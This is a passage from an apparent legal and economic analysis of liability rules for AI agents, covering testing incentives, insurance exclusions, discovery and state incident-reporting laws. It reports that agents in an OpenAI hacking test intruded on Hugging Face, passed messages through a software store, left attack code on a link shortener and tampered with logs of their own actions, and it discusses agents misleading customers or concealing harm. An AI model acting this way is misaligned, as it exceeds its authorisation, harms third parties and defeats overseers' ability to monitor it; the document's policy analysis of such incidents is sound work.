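Under negligence, by contrast, a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing. A court that applies the Learned Hand test and considers only the injury would not require basic testing, because it costs $40,000 and avoids only $36,000 of harm. The company would skip it and owe the patient nothing for doing so, though she could still argue that it should have spent $4,800 on cooled vans. If the court counts both harms, basic testing avoids $108,000 of harm, so the court would require it, but still not thorough testing.

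When both harms count, negligence and strict liability lead companies to do the same testing, but the remaining $72,000 of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the company under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty not to release agents that cheat people would let a court count the refunds when deciding how much testing a developer should have done.

Companies can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable, so some may test more than they need to. That would be rare in this example. Even if thorough testing guaranteed a win in court, it would be worth the cost only if the company thought a court was at least 83% likely to find basic testing inadequate.

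The company also has to know how likely harm is, and without testing it probably doesn't. If its managers believed that the risk was 5% and that basic testing would lower it to 2%, they would expect testing to save only $27,000, so they would skip it even under full liability.

### The company keeps the refunds

The calculation so far treats the refunds like the injury, but the company gained the $600,000 that its customers lost, so making it repay that money only cancels the gain.

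If the company pays for both harms but keeps the refunds, its net loss is $300,000. Its expected costs are then $60,000 without testing and $64,000 with basic testing, so it does no testing even though every victim receives full compensation.

A penalty on top of compensation would fix this. A penalty between about $33,000 and $900,000 would lead the company to do basic testing, and a larger one would lead it to test thoroughly. Courts can award punitive damages for fraud, and California's civil penalties could reach $10 million, far more than it would take to get the company to test.

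It seems better to count the customers' lost refunds and disregard the company's gain, because the customers had a right to the money. An economist could object that the messages moved money from customers to the company without destroying any, so only the injury is a loss to society and the best choice is not to test. But that reasoning would also make most fraud harmless, even though people who can't trust what companies tell them spend time and money protecting themselves.

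Compensation may be enough to deter a harm like the injury, which saved the company little, but deterring profitable deception probably requires more than compensation.

### Companies with too little to lose

A delivery company with only $250,000 to lose does no testing under strict liability, because bankruptcy limits its expected loss to $50,000, and basic testing would raise its total expected cost to $60,000.

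Negligence gives this company a better incentive to test if the court counts both harms. The company can then avoid all liability by spending $40,000 on basic testing, which costs less than a 20% chance of losing everything. Negligence has this advantage only for companies with assets between $200,000 and $333,333, because richer companies test under either rule and poorer ones don't test under either.

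Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to developers, since a model could cause more damage than any of them could pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three sets of precautions:

- A basic set costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%.
- An advanced set costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive set costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%.

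The comprehensive set is best for society. But under strict liability, the developer can lose at most its $5 billion, so it chooses the basic set, with a total expected cost of $60 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive sets of safety measures. On his figures, that is true only of the advanced set. If a court would accept that set as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and saves $10 million. The comprehensive set costs $200 million, which is more than the developer would ever expect to lose by adopting only the basic set. The developer would therefore take more care under a court that accepted the advanced set than under one that applied the Learned Hand test strictly. The strict court would require the comprehensive set, and the developer would then choose the basic one, as it would under strict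 liability.

He also argues that negligence helps a company's lawyers persuade its executives to test well, because the lawyers can say that good testing might save the company from bankruptcy. They can't say this under strict liability, since the company would owe the same damages however well it had tested. This is plausible, though a lawyer could still point out that testing makes a disaster less likely.

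Neither rule leads a company to spend enough on safety when the possible harm is 40 times what the company owns. Weil's proposal to add punitive damages to smaller accidents is partly an answer to this problem, since the developer would pay before the disaster, while it still had money. Ramakrishnan would rather have government or independent experts check precautions before release.

### Using the agent less

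A company can also reduce harm by using its agent for fewer jobs, or not at all. Economists call the amount of use the activity level and distinguish it from the level of care.

Suppose the agent would save the delivery company $100,000 compared with human dispatchers who would have caused neither harm. Under negligence, the company spends $40,000 on basic testing, owes nothing more, and gains $60,000 by using the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to spend $112,000, so it keeps the dispatchers. Strict liability gives the better result here because the agent costs society $12,000 more than it saves.

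Weil uses this difference to argue for strict liability. In his view, a developer is liable under negligence law only if it left out a reasonable precaution, so the law doesn't cover harm from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid reasoned similarly that people should not play cricket where they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers said they had taken reasonable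 precautions.

This answer works well for release, which is a single decision that a jury can judge. It works less well for the amount of use, because a jury could hardly say that 80,000 deliveries were reasonable but 60,000 would have been better. Strict liability handles this without anyone having to choose a number, because the company pays for the harm each extra delivery can be expected to cause.

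If the developer is liable, it has to convey that information through the price of its model. Many developers charge by usage, so they could spread the remaining $72,000 over 80,000 orders by adding 90 cents to each. But a company shipping socks would then pay the same surcharge per order as one shipping insulin. Developers would have to vary their prices by risk, and they often don't know what customers use their models for.

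Strict liability can also lead companies to reduce an activity too much when other people receive most of its benefit, as with the model that answers questions about medicine doses.

### When one company pays and another can retrain

So far, the delivery company has both paid for the harm and controlled the testing. But if only the developer can retrain the model, making the delivery company pay gives the developer no direct reason to spend the $40,000.

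*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in doing so. In the paper's example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

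Gabison and Xian describe the argument that an agent's provider should be liable because users may be unable to recognize a defect or change how the agent works. Providers object that they can't anticipate every use and don't want to take on a risk of unknown size. Gabison and Xian therefore turn to the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law makes bear the loss, as long as the law is clear.

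In the example, basic testing would save the delivery company $108,000 in expected damages and cost the developer $40,000, so both would be better off if the delivery company paid the developer any amount between those figures to do the testing. In practice, the delivery company might struggle to verify that the testing had happened, and a small customer on standard terms has little chance of getting the developer to agree to a training run.

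Private bargaining is even harder when a model has several customers. If one round of testing protects every company that uses the model in the same way, thorough testing becomes the best choice once there are two such customers, because the extra $60,000 prevents $90,000 of harm. But each customer would save only $45,000, so neither would pay the extra $60,000 alone, and each would prefer that the other paid.

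Developer liability would solve this, because the developer would face the combined losses. Even liability for injuries alone would then be enough to justify basic testing, which would save a developer with two such customers $72,000. This is probably the best economic argument for letting the patient sue the developer under products liability. It does not apply to the missing temperature limit, which only the delivery company or its integrator could have added.

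A developer can undo the effect of liability by requiring anyone who uses its model to indemnify it, which means promising to cover its legal losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the institute's model legislation, says that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can barely test or fix the underlying model. The legislation would therefore void such indemnities.

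How much an indemnity weakens the developer's incentive to test depends on who gives it. If a delivery company worth $250,000 indemnifies the developer for the full $900,000, it can pay only $250,000, so the developer still has $650,000 at stake and would still do basic testing. A large company can cover the full amount, so its indemnity moves the whole incentive to a business that can't retrain the model. But a large company also has the bargaining power to insist on evidence of testing.

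Colorado's law on automated decisions divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers, and limits how they can shift it by contract. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, the developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended, advertised or contracted for. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* adds that the law voids indemnities that would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts. A similar rule for injuries would preserve the developer's incentive to spend on safety, but would prevent two well-informed companies from assigning a risk to whichever could bear it more easily.

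### Joint liability and where jurors put the blame

When two companies are at fault, states differ on what the victim can collect from each. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from either one, which matters most when the other has no money.

Suppose again that only the developer can do the testing, and that a jury would assign it 20% of the fault and the delivery company 80%. Under proportionate liability, the developer would owe $180,000. Basic testing would save it only $21,600, so it would not test. Under joint and several liability, a delivery company with only $250,000 would pay all of that, and the developer would pay the remaining $650,000. The developer would then choose to test, because testing would save it $78,000.

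Some courts divide an insolvent party's share among those who can pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court raised the solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. This protects victims, but it can leave a party that was only slightly careless paying for much harm it could not have prevented.

The division also depends on jurors, who may want to blame the agent itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping or a deletion of business data. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't bear legal fault.

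About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they had to reassign that blame, they often did not give all of it to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the system, some of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both. Counting only increases beyond a proportional rise in everyone's share, the figure is 26 of 95. One participant first put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the system. In the second round, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

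If real juries did this, companies would expect to pay less than their fair share. The effect on testing might be small, because a company liable for both harms would still do basic testing as long as it expected to pay at least 37% of the victims' losses. The shift is more dangerous in states that deny compensation to victims who bear half the fault or more, since a company there could end up paying nothing. But the victims in these stories were often careless. One had ignored two emails recommending backups. Jurors would have much less reason to blame a patient who simply received a box of insulin.

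*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* proposes joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. A common worry is that sympathetic jurors will invent fault for a rich defendant so that the victim gets paid. The experiment somewhat eases this worry. After participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, only 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But participants decided alone, with no real money at stake, so a jury that has seen an injured patient in court for two weeks might behave differently.

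### Insurance and the exclusions of 2026

Insurance can encourage or discourage safer behaviour, depending on whether the insurer can check a company's testing. An insurer that can check might charge $180,000 to cover an untested agent and $72,000 to cover one with basic testing, so a company that spent $40,000 on basic testing would save $108,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge every company the same, and they have no reason to test.

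Insurers have recently begun to stop covering this risk. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because they did not exclude such losses. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that in January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model that has learned from data and can create content or responses.

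The patient's injury could easily fall within this exclusion. Although the agent chose a van and wrote nothing harmful, the definition depends on what the system can create, and a dispatch agent built on a language model can create text.

Lyons thinks the insurers' concern is rational. One badly calibrated system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and there is little history of losses to base a price on. Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking two decades ago, when they excluded it from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber cover.

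The exclusions appear to be spreading. An insurance lawyer quoted in Carrier Management (2026) has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use three standard AI forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also appearing in errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. The insurer Berkley has introduced an exclusion that it labels "absolute" (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

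Losing insurance cover may improve a large company's incentives, because the company then bears the whole loss itself. The effect is worse for a small company. The delivery company with $250,000, for example, could no longer pay the patient, and would itself have too little incentive to test.

Separate policies are starting to appear. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one for American businesses whose agents act on their behalf. But the companies that most need such a policy have the least reason to buy it. With full cover and basic testing, the small delivery company would pay $112,000 in testing and premiums to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. It would be better off without insurance unless a customer, a lender or the law required it. If the law required full cover and the insurer could check the testing, the small company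 would face the same costs as a rich one and would choose basic testing.

### Agents inside their own companies

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", for AI agents to run. It would have registered human owners, and could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An agent would need the A-corp's digital credentials to act for it. Anything an agent did with those credentials would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could never argue that a rogue subagent had exceeded its authority.

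Some proponents of A-corps favor limited liability, which means that the owners would normally lose only what they had invested. They argue that making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing agents that nobody can trace.

The danger is that a company could put its agent in an A-corp with very little money. If the delivery company gave its A-corp $100,000, the A-corp's expected loss without testing would be $20,000 under either strict liability or negligence, so it would not spend $40,000 on basic testing. Strict liability would lead it to do that testing only if it had more than $333,333 or had to carry insurance.

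Arbel and colleagues point out that existing law would still hold the owners liable in many cases. A court can hold an owner liable for the owner's own wrongs, or disregard the company's separate existence if the owner has abused it. They would accept broader vicarious liability, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed that these rules were not enough. Liability for the owner's own wrongs would probably cover a delivery company that had forgotten to mention temperature. It would not cover one that had taken reasonable care, which is when vicarious liability would have helped the patient.

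They also argue, more unusually, that the threat of losing money would influence the agents themselves. An agent needs computing power and other resources to achieve its goals, so one that runs an A-corp would avoid conduct that led to large damages. This might work for an agent told to minimize costs, if it counted legal costs. But the argument assumes the agent plans far enough ahead to consider a lawsuit, and the agents that caused trouble in 2026 often took reckless shortcuts to finish the task in front of them. An agent that weighed legal costs might also learn to conceal harm so that victims wouldn't find out and sue.

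### Evidence from medical devices

All of this assumes that companies respond to liability roughly as the calculation predicts. Some of the best evidence on how they respond comes from the medical device industry, and it concerns innovation more than safety.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. The risk rose after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Galasso and Luo used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. They found that innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers showed no significant change.

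In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo matched data on product liability suits against leading medical device companies with data on new products. After litigation, companies became less likely to introduce new products in the same category of device, even if they had not been sued themselves. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

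Both studies suggest that liability can discourage innovation, though only the implant study found a fall in invention. Neither shows whether patients became safer, because a count of patents or new products doesn't show whether a company abandoned a dangerous implant or a useful one.

Evidence on safety itself is more indirect. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawsuits helped to start car recalls by uncovering defects. If that is typical, lawsuits can make products safer by revealing defects as well as by imposing damages. The simple calculation leaves out the first effect.

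The implant study is the closer parallel to AI agents, because a model developer, like a polymer supplier, sells an ingredient that other companies turn into products. If developers had to pay whenever a small customer couldn't, some might refuse to license their models to companies that deliver medicines but keep building new models as before. A polymer supplier, though, has little influence over how an implant behaves in the body, so leaving the market may be its only precaution. A developer can also retrain its model, and many can monitor how customers use it.

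In 1998, Congress responded to a shortage of implant materials by shielding most suppliers from lawsuits over harm caused by implants. A similar shield for AI developers might keep models available to small companies, but it would remove developers' incentive to retrain the models, which only they can do.

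## How each rule affects testing, record-keeping and disclosure

A developer can retrain a model to behave better only after someone has found out how it misbehaves. That requires running tests and keeping and reading logs, which creates documents. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A company that looks for problems may therefore create evidence that can be used against it.

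### How a test becomes evidence

Suppose the developer of the dispatch agent's model runs simulated deliveries and finds that the model picks uncooled vans for medicines in 5% of runs. Further training lowers the rate to 1%, and an engineer records this in an email. The developer then releases the model and the patient falls ill. Her lawyer can use the email to show the jury that the developer knew the model sometimes made this mistake. A rival that never ran the simulation has no such email, though its model may still make the mistake 5% of the time.

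The email would do no harm if the developer had eliminated the problem. But developers can rarely reduce a bad tendency in a language model to zero, so a useful test often leaves a record that the developer knew about a risk and accepted it.

Ramakrishnan points out that a record of testing can support a defense of reasonable care, but it can also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Bad publicity discourages disclosure even without a lawsuit. On the day OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios covered it under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

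The extra damages don't have to be large to change a company's decision. In the earlier testing example, a delivery company liable for both harms saved $68,000 by doing basic testing, which left an 8% chance of harm. If its test records would add more than $850,000 to the award whenever harm happened anyway, the company would save money by not testing. That threshold is less than the $900,000 it would owe in compensation, and courts often allow punitive damages of that size.

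Tests can also help a defendant. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer to the *Raine* suit, in which the company says that GPT-4o passed thorough safety testing before release. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has good reason to run tests, but also an incentive to choose ones that its model will pass.

### Collective knowledge and willful blindness

The collective knowledge doctrine adds together what a company's employees know, so a company gains nothing by keeping the engineer who tests an agent away from the pharmacist who would understand the result. But the doctrine also gives companies a reason to leave reports unread, because any report that an employee reads could supply the knowledge missing from a case against the company, and courts have so far counted only what people know.

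OpenAI's technical report describes an alert that would fit such a case. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Without the tool, there would be no alert for a court to consider alongside what other staff knew.

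The law of willful blindness limits how much a defendant can gain by avoiding knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known it was infringing a patent. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

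A manager who cancels the delivery simulation because she expects a bad result would probably meet this test, but a company that never thought of running it would not. It might also be hard to prove a case against a manager who blamed the budget. "Should have known" standards, such as negligence, cover more of these cases because a jury can ask what reasonable testing would have revealed. They usually lead only to compensation, while proof of actual knowledge can lead to much more serious consequences.

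Perrier counts avoiding an easy and reliable check as willful blindness, and he adds that a board has a weak excuse for not knowing something it could have found in milliseconds. But his formula also gives companies a reason to keep bad records. In the insulin example, a good search tool raised the delivery company's score from 0.06 to 0.82, so the company could protect itself by never buying one. A court could remove this incentive by asking what tools a reasonable company of that kind would have.

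### Monitoring under respondeat superior

An employer's liability under *respondeat superior* does not depend on what it knew, so a company gains no defense by staying ignorant. Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, explained in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that the rule can still discourage monitoring, because monitoring prevents some wrongs but makes the remaining ones more likely to come to light.

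The amount a company can expect to pay is the number of people wronged, multiplied by the chance that each recovers damages and by the loss to each. Monitoring reduces the number of people wronged but can raise the chance that each of them recovers.

Suppose that without monitoring, the agent misleads all 4,000 refund customers and 2% of them recover their $150. The company expects to pay $12,000. With monitoring, a manager notices the pattern halfway through, reports it and stops it, so only 2,000 customers lose money. But her report would be strong evidence in a class action, which raises the chance of recovery to 50% and the company's expected payout to $150,000. Monitoring halves the harm but makes the expected payout more than 12 times as large. It would save the company money only if the chance of recovery stayed below 4%.

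This effect is weaker in the insulin case, because a hospital patient already knows that something went wrong. It also depends on the kind of monitoring. Software can check each message before the agent sends it, and blocking a harmful message prevents both the harm and any claim over it. Arlen's problem mostly concerns reviews that find harm after it has happened.

Arlen was writing about employees, who may behave better if they expect their employer to catch them. An AI agent has no job to lose, so monitoring helps only if the company acts on what it finds.

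### Records of rejected designs

A developer facing a design-defect claim is in a better position if it looked for safer designs and can explain its choice. But the search also leaves a list of the alternatives the developer rejected and what each would have cost, which the patient's expert would otherwise have to work out from scratch.

*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) is the best-known case in which a manufacturer's own safety tests counted against it. Ford's crash tests had shown that a rear collision could rupture the Pinto's fuel tank, and Ford could have strengthened the car cheaply. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Ford was to blame for ignoring the results, but the jury would have had much less reason to be angry at a manufacturer that had run no tests.

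Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. The delivery company could therefore add a temperature limit without admitting that it should have had one all along. But courts have mostly held that this rule does not protect the investigation that led to the repair. California's courts do not apply the state's version of this rule to strict products liability claims.

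### Whether lawsuits reveal more than they conceal

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone can create perverse incentives for frontier AI developers. They have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks, but the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look. He notes that the problem is worse for AI because regulators often require makers of other dangerous products to test them.

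Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this. Nobody would have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the defendant. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs of who used it and for what. If it publishes the weights instead, the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a legal incentive to publish, even if publishing makes harm more likely. Negligence weakens that incentive because a jury could find the release careless.

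Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira make the main counterargument in a 2022 article on liability and information, which Ramakrishnan discusses. They argue that negligence suits reveal how companies behave because a plaintiff who has to prove fault must investigate the company's precautions and internal debates. A plaintiff who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate. The suits against OpenAI offer some support for this argument. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and several other complaints make similar allegations.

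Jacob and Shapira may be right about documents that already exist, while Ramakrishnan may be right about whether companies will keep creating them. The first lawsuits against an industry may reveal a great deal, but its lawyers may then advise companies to write less down. Many cases also settle on confidential terms, so the public may never see what the plaintiff found.

Ramakrishnan accepts that his malfunction inference would give plaintiffs less reason to investigate, but defends it. He thinks it is arguably wrong to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs so that everyone else can learn something. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct, because such evidence increases their damages.

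### The records that Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face had good records of the attack on its own servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. But the records could not show what anyone at OpenAI had known or failed to check, and a negligence claim would depend on that.

Delangue made his demand for the agents' execution records, or traces, public on July 25, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The traces would have let others study every action the agents took. The Next Web reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had not publicly agreed, and that nothing could force it to, since Delangue had not sued and no regulator had ordered disclosure. Publishing the traces would also have shown competitors in detail how OpenAI's models behave without safeguards.

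OpenAI disclosed a good deal in other ways. It contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, according to OpenAI (2026), and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But it controlled what the public saw. METR and Redwood Research explain that OpenAI could redact non-public information other than the general terms of their work. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that it asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13. The June 27 alert fell outside that period and is public because OpenAI chose to describe it.

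Outsiders later found more evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from links the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. The links had been there for over two months. Hugging Face had not known about them, though it said it already had copies of the code. People learned more about the agents from this find, but not about OpenAI's staff.

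A lawsuit would have let Hugging Face demand OpenAI's documents and question its employees under oath, but such discovery is of little use to a victim who can't afford to sue or doesn't want to. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thinks Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was not big enough to take on a leading AI developer in court. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner, and a company may not want to sue a partner.

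*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint by LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI, quotes the company's own published account of the test. Another developer might therefore decide to say less after an incident, although silence would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion first and the agents had left traces in public.

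### Missing logs

In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that a company's lost electronic records were unfavorable to it, but only if the company should have kept them for an expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never logged its agent's actions, or that routinely deletes the logs every month, does not normally face this penalty.

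This gap is serious for the refund customers, whose fraud claim may depend on what the logs show about the agent's aim. *Acting with AI* would make good logging part of the developer's duty of care. That would be of limited help, because a victim can recover for a breach of duty only if the breach caused her loss, and a missing log did not spoil the insulin or mislead a customer.

Victims would gain more from a presumption that a missing log would have supported their account. The company would then gain little by not keeping one. English courts can already do something similar when a defendant had a duty to keep the record. The difficulty is deciding what companies must keep, and for how long. A company that delivers medicines has a good reason to delete messages about its customers' health, so a legislature would probably have to set the rules.

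### Protecting companies that look

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if the company meets certain conditions, such as testing its agent and acting on the results. American law already protects some safety investigations in other fields. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits but does not protect ordinary medical records. Similarly, plaintiffs in damages suits cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though courts generally admit its investigators' factual findings.

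Both rules try to protect the analysis while leaving the facts available. For an AI agent, a court could exclude the developer's discussion of why its model misled people but admit the messages and logs. Test results are harder to classify because they are facts, but they exist only because the company chose to test. If courts exclude them, the patient may lose her best evidence. A reasonable compromise would let her use a test result to prove a defect or carelessness. If the company had disclosed the result and tried to fix the problem, she could not also use it to obtain punitive damages. She would still receive full compensation, and the company would not owe punitive damages because it had tested.

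Protected reports could also make outside investigations easier. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. A developer that allowed this would take a large legal risk if plaintiffs could use everything the investigators wrote.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalizing developers that don't look for the harms their systems could cause. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had neither discovered and disclosed the harm nor taken reasonable steps to do so, or if it had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts.

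In the testing example, the penalty for ignorance could be much smaller than the penalty for knowledge. An untested agent has a 20% chance of causing harm, and an agent with basic testing has an 8% chance. If the company pays an extra *K* when its records show it knew of the danger, and an extra *I* when it never looked, the expected extra payments are equal when 0.2*I* = 0.08*K*. *I* needs to be only 40% of *K*. This approach leaves victims with all the evidence, but it works only after a plaintiff has won, and winning is harder against a company that has no records.

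Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules will be enough. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation of AI might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate the risks and let independent parties check that they do.

### State reporting and audit laws

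California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers must give the date and nature of the incident and say whether it involved a frontier model.

At a hearing on August 10, a state official said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a reportable incident, according to Mission Local. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the committee describes as one that would result in more than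 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade the developer's controls. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had tampered with logs of their own actions, so this category arguably applied.

A report would not have helped Hugging Face much anyway, because it goes to the state and is exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share it with other officials. The exemption gives the developer only limited protection, since it does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit.

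Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential too. O'Melveny, another law firm, puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. A developer that expected to lose far more than that in court over an incident could still be better off hiding it.

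New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Faster reporting helps regulators contain an incident but does little for a victim who never sees the report.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses the incentive not to test more directly, because it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If auditors test for dangerous behavior themselves, a developer can't avoid the evidence by not testing, and courts can punish it for what it knew without discouraging testing. But if auditors only check that a developer follows its own published policies, the developer could protect itself by promising very little in them.

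All three laws apply to developers of frontier models. None of them requires the delivery company, which left temperature out of its agent's constraints, to test the agent, keep its logs or tell anyone about the insulin.
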